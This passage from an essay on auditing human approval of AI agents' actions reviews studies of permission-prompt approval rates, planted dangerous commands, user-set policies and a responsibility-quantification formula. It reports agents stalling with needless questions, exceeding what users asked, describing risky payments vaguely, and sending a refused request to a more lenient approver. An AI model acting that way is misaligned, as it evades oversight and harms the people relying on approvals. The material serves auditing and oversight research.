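A penalty for asking can be too large, though. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty reduced unnecessary requests, but a larger one could also lower accuracy. The researchers tracked the agent's accuracy alongside its requests to find out whether it asked less because it had improved or because it was avoiding the penalty. The same comparison would help with the payment agent. If its requests fall and losses rise, the penalty is probably too large.

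The wording of a question gives another clue. *InfoPO* (2026) separates questions about a specific missing item, such as an order number, from general ones such as "Could you tell me more?" An agent that mostly asks general questions may be stalling, but an agent can also stall by asking a specific question that the user has already answered.

### Was the approval a real decision?

Even a justified hand-off is useless if the human approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may find more to dislike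 in a plan than in a single command.

Planted commands are better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the clerk's 30% catch rate fell in the same proportion, to about 9%, asking her would be worth 0.009 instead of 0.03.

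Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But other evidence also points to careless approvals. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

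Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action let about 40% of these unwanted actions through. Others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since this group had fewer prompts.

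### How much of the decision was the human's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the final action comes from the human's own judgement and not from the system. Their formula uses *entropy*, H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same. If Z is the final action and Y is everything the system perceived, concluded and recommended, then

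human's share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the system did. The human's share is 0 if she always follows the system's advice, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her choices are unrelated to the system.

Suppose an agent contributes only advice, and in 100 cases it recommends making 80 payments and holding 20. The clerk makes 76 of the 80 and holds 4. Of the other 20, she holds 16 and makes 4. The entropy of her decisions is 0.72, and 0.37 remains once we know the advice, so her share is 0.37 / 0.72 = 0.52. She followed the advice in 92 of the 100 cases, but eight departures are a lot when she held only 20 payments.

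Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a simplified weapon system in which the human always has the final say. When the system was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and both had the same priorities, the human's share fell below 20%. An operator can therefore have full authority but contribute little, and so easily end up in a moral crumple zone. People seem to sense some of this, since participants in the experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) felt more responsible when their share under the model was larger.

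The measure shows where a decision came from but not whether it was a good one. A clerk who flipped a coin would get a share of 1. If she instead confirmed every payment, the formula would give 0/0, because an outcome that never varies has no uncertainty to divide. The measure also needs a long record of similar decisions, made by a human whose habits don't change.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for a single event. One compares what the human believed with what she would have believed from the system's information alone and from her own information alone. If the clerk knew only what the agent showed her, her share of the responsibility is 0.

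The other score measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It is 1 if she chose the best option, and it falls as the expected loss from choosing a worse one grows. Suppose ringing the supplier would have cost $15 of her time. If she thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the details were false, confirming without ringing had an expected cost of $10, so her score is 1. If a warning had raised the chance to 1 in 20, the expected cost would have been $500, or $485 more than ringing. Her score would then be almost 0 with the amounts in dollars, but e^(−0.485) = 0.62 with the amounts in thousands of dollars. The score can therefore be used to compare decisions on the same scale, but not as a percentage of blame.

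### What an auditor can check

An auditor rarely has enough data to calculate these measures, but can still check the main facts about a hand-off.

| Question | The lost payment | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent tell her? | To log in and confirm | The saved request and screen |
| What did it leave out? | That the account was new and that it hadn't checked it | Everything the agent had read before it asked |
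| How much time did she have? | Two minutes, if she took control at 14:01 and the payment arrived at 14:03 | The start and end of the takeover, and how many other requests were waiting |
| How often does she refuse? | She catches 30% of false details | Her responses to planted invoices |

A request for approval may omit details because of the product rather than the agent's training. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products show only a question such as "Allow this action?" with no context. If the agent writes its own requests, the auditor should compare many of them. If they always leave out the same details, that suggests a poor template, but it is much more suspicious if the agent describes routine payments fully and risky ones vaguely.

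Requiring a hand-off doesn't guarantee it will contain anything useful. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) tested a model on 300 financial cases and added fixed rules that forced it to defer some of them. A measure of empty deferrals fell from 0.273 to 0.074, but only because the forced deferrals always included the required information. The model's voluntary deferrals were no better than before.

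The auditor should also find out whether the reviewer benefits from approving the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an agent's work shouldn't also benefit from it. A clerk whose manager judges her by how many invoices she clears has a reason to click Confirm, however good the warning is.

Finally, the auditor should check what the agent did after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This is helpful if the agent looks up the supplier's usual account after a payment is refused. But if it sends the same request to a colleague who approves more readily, the log will show a human approval even though the agent chose the approver.
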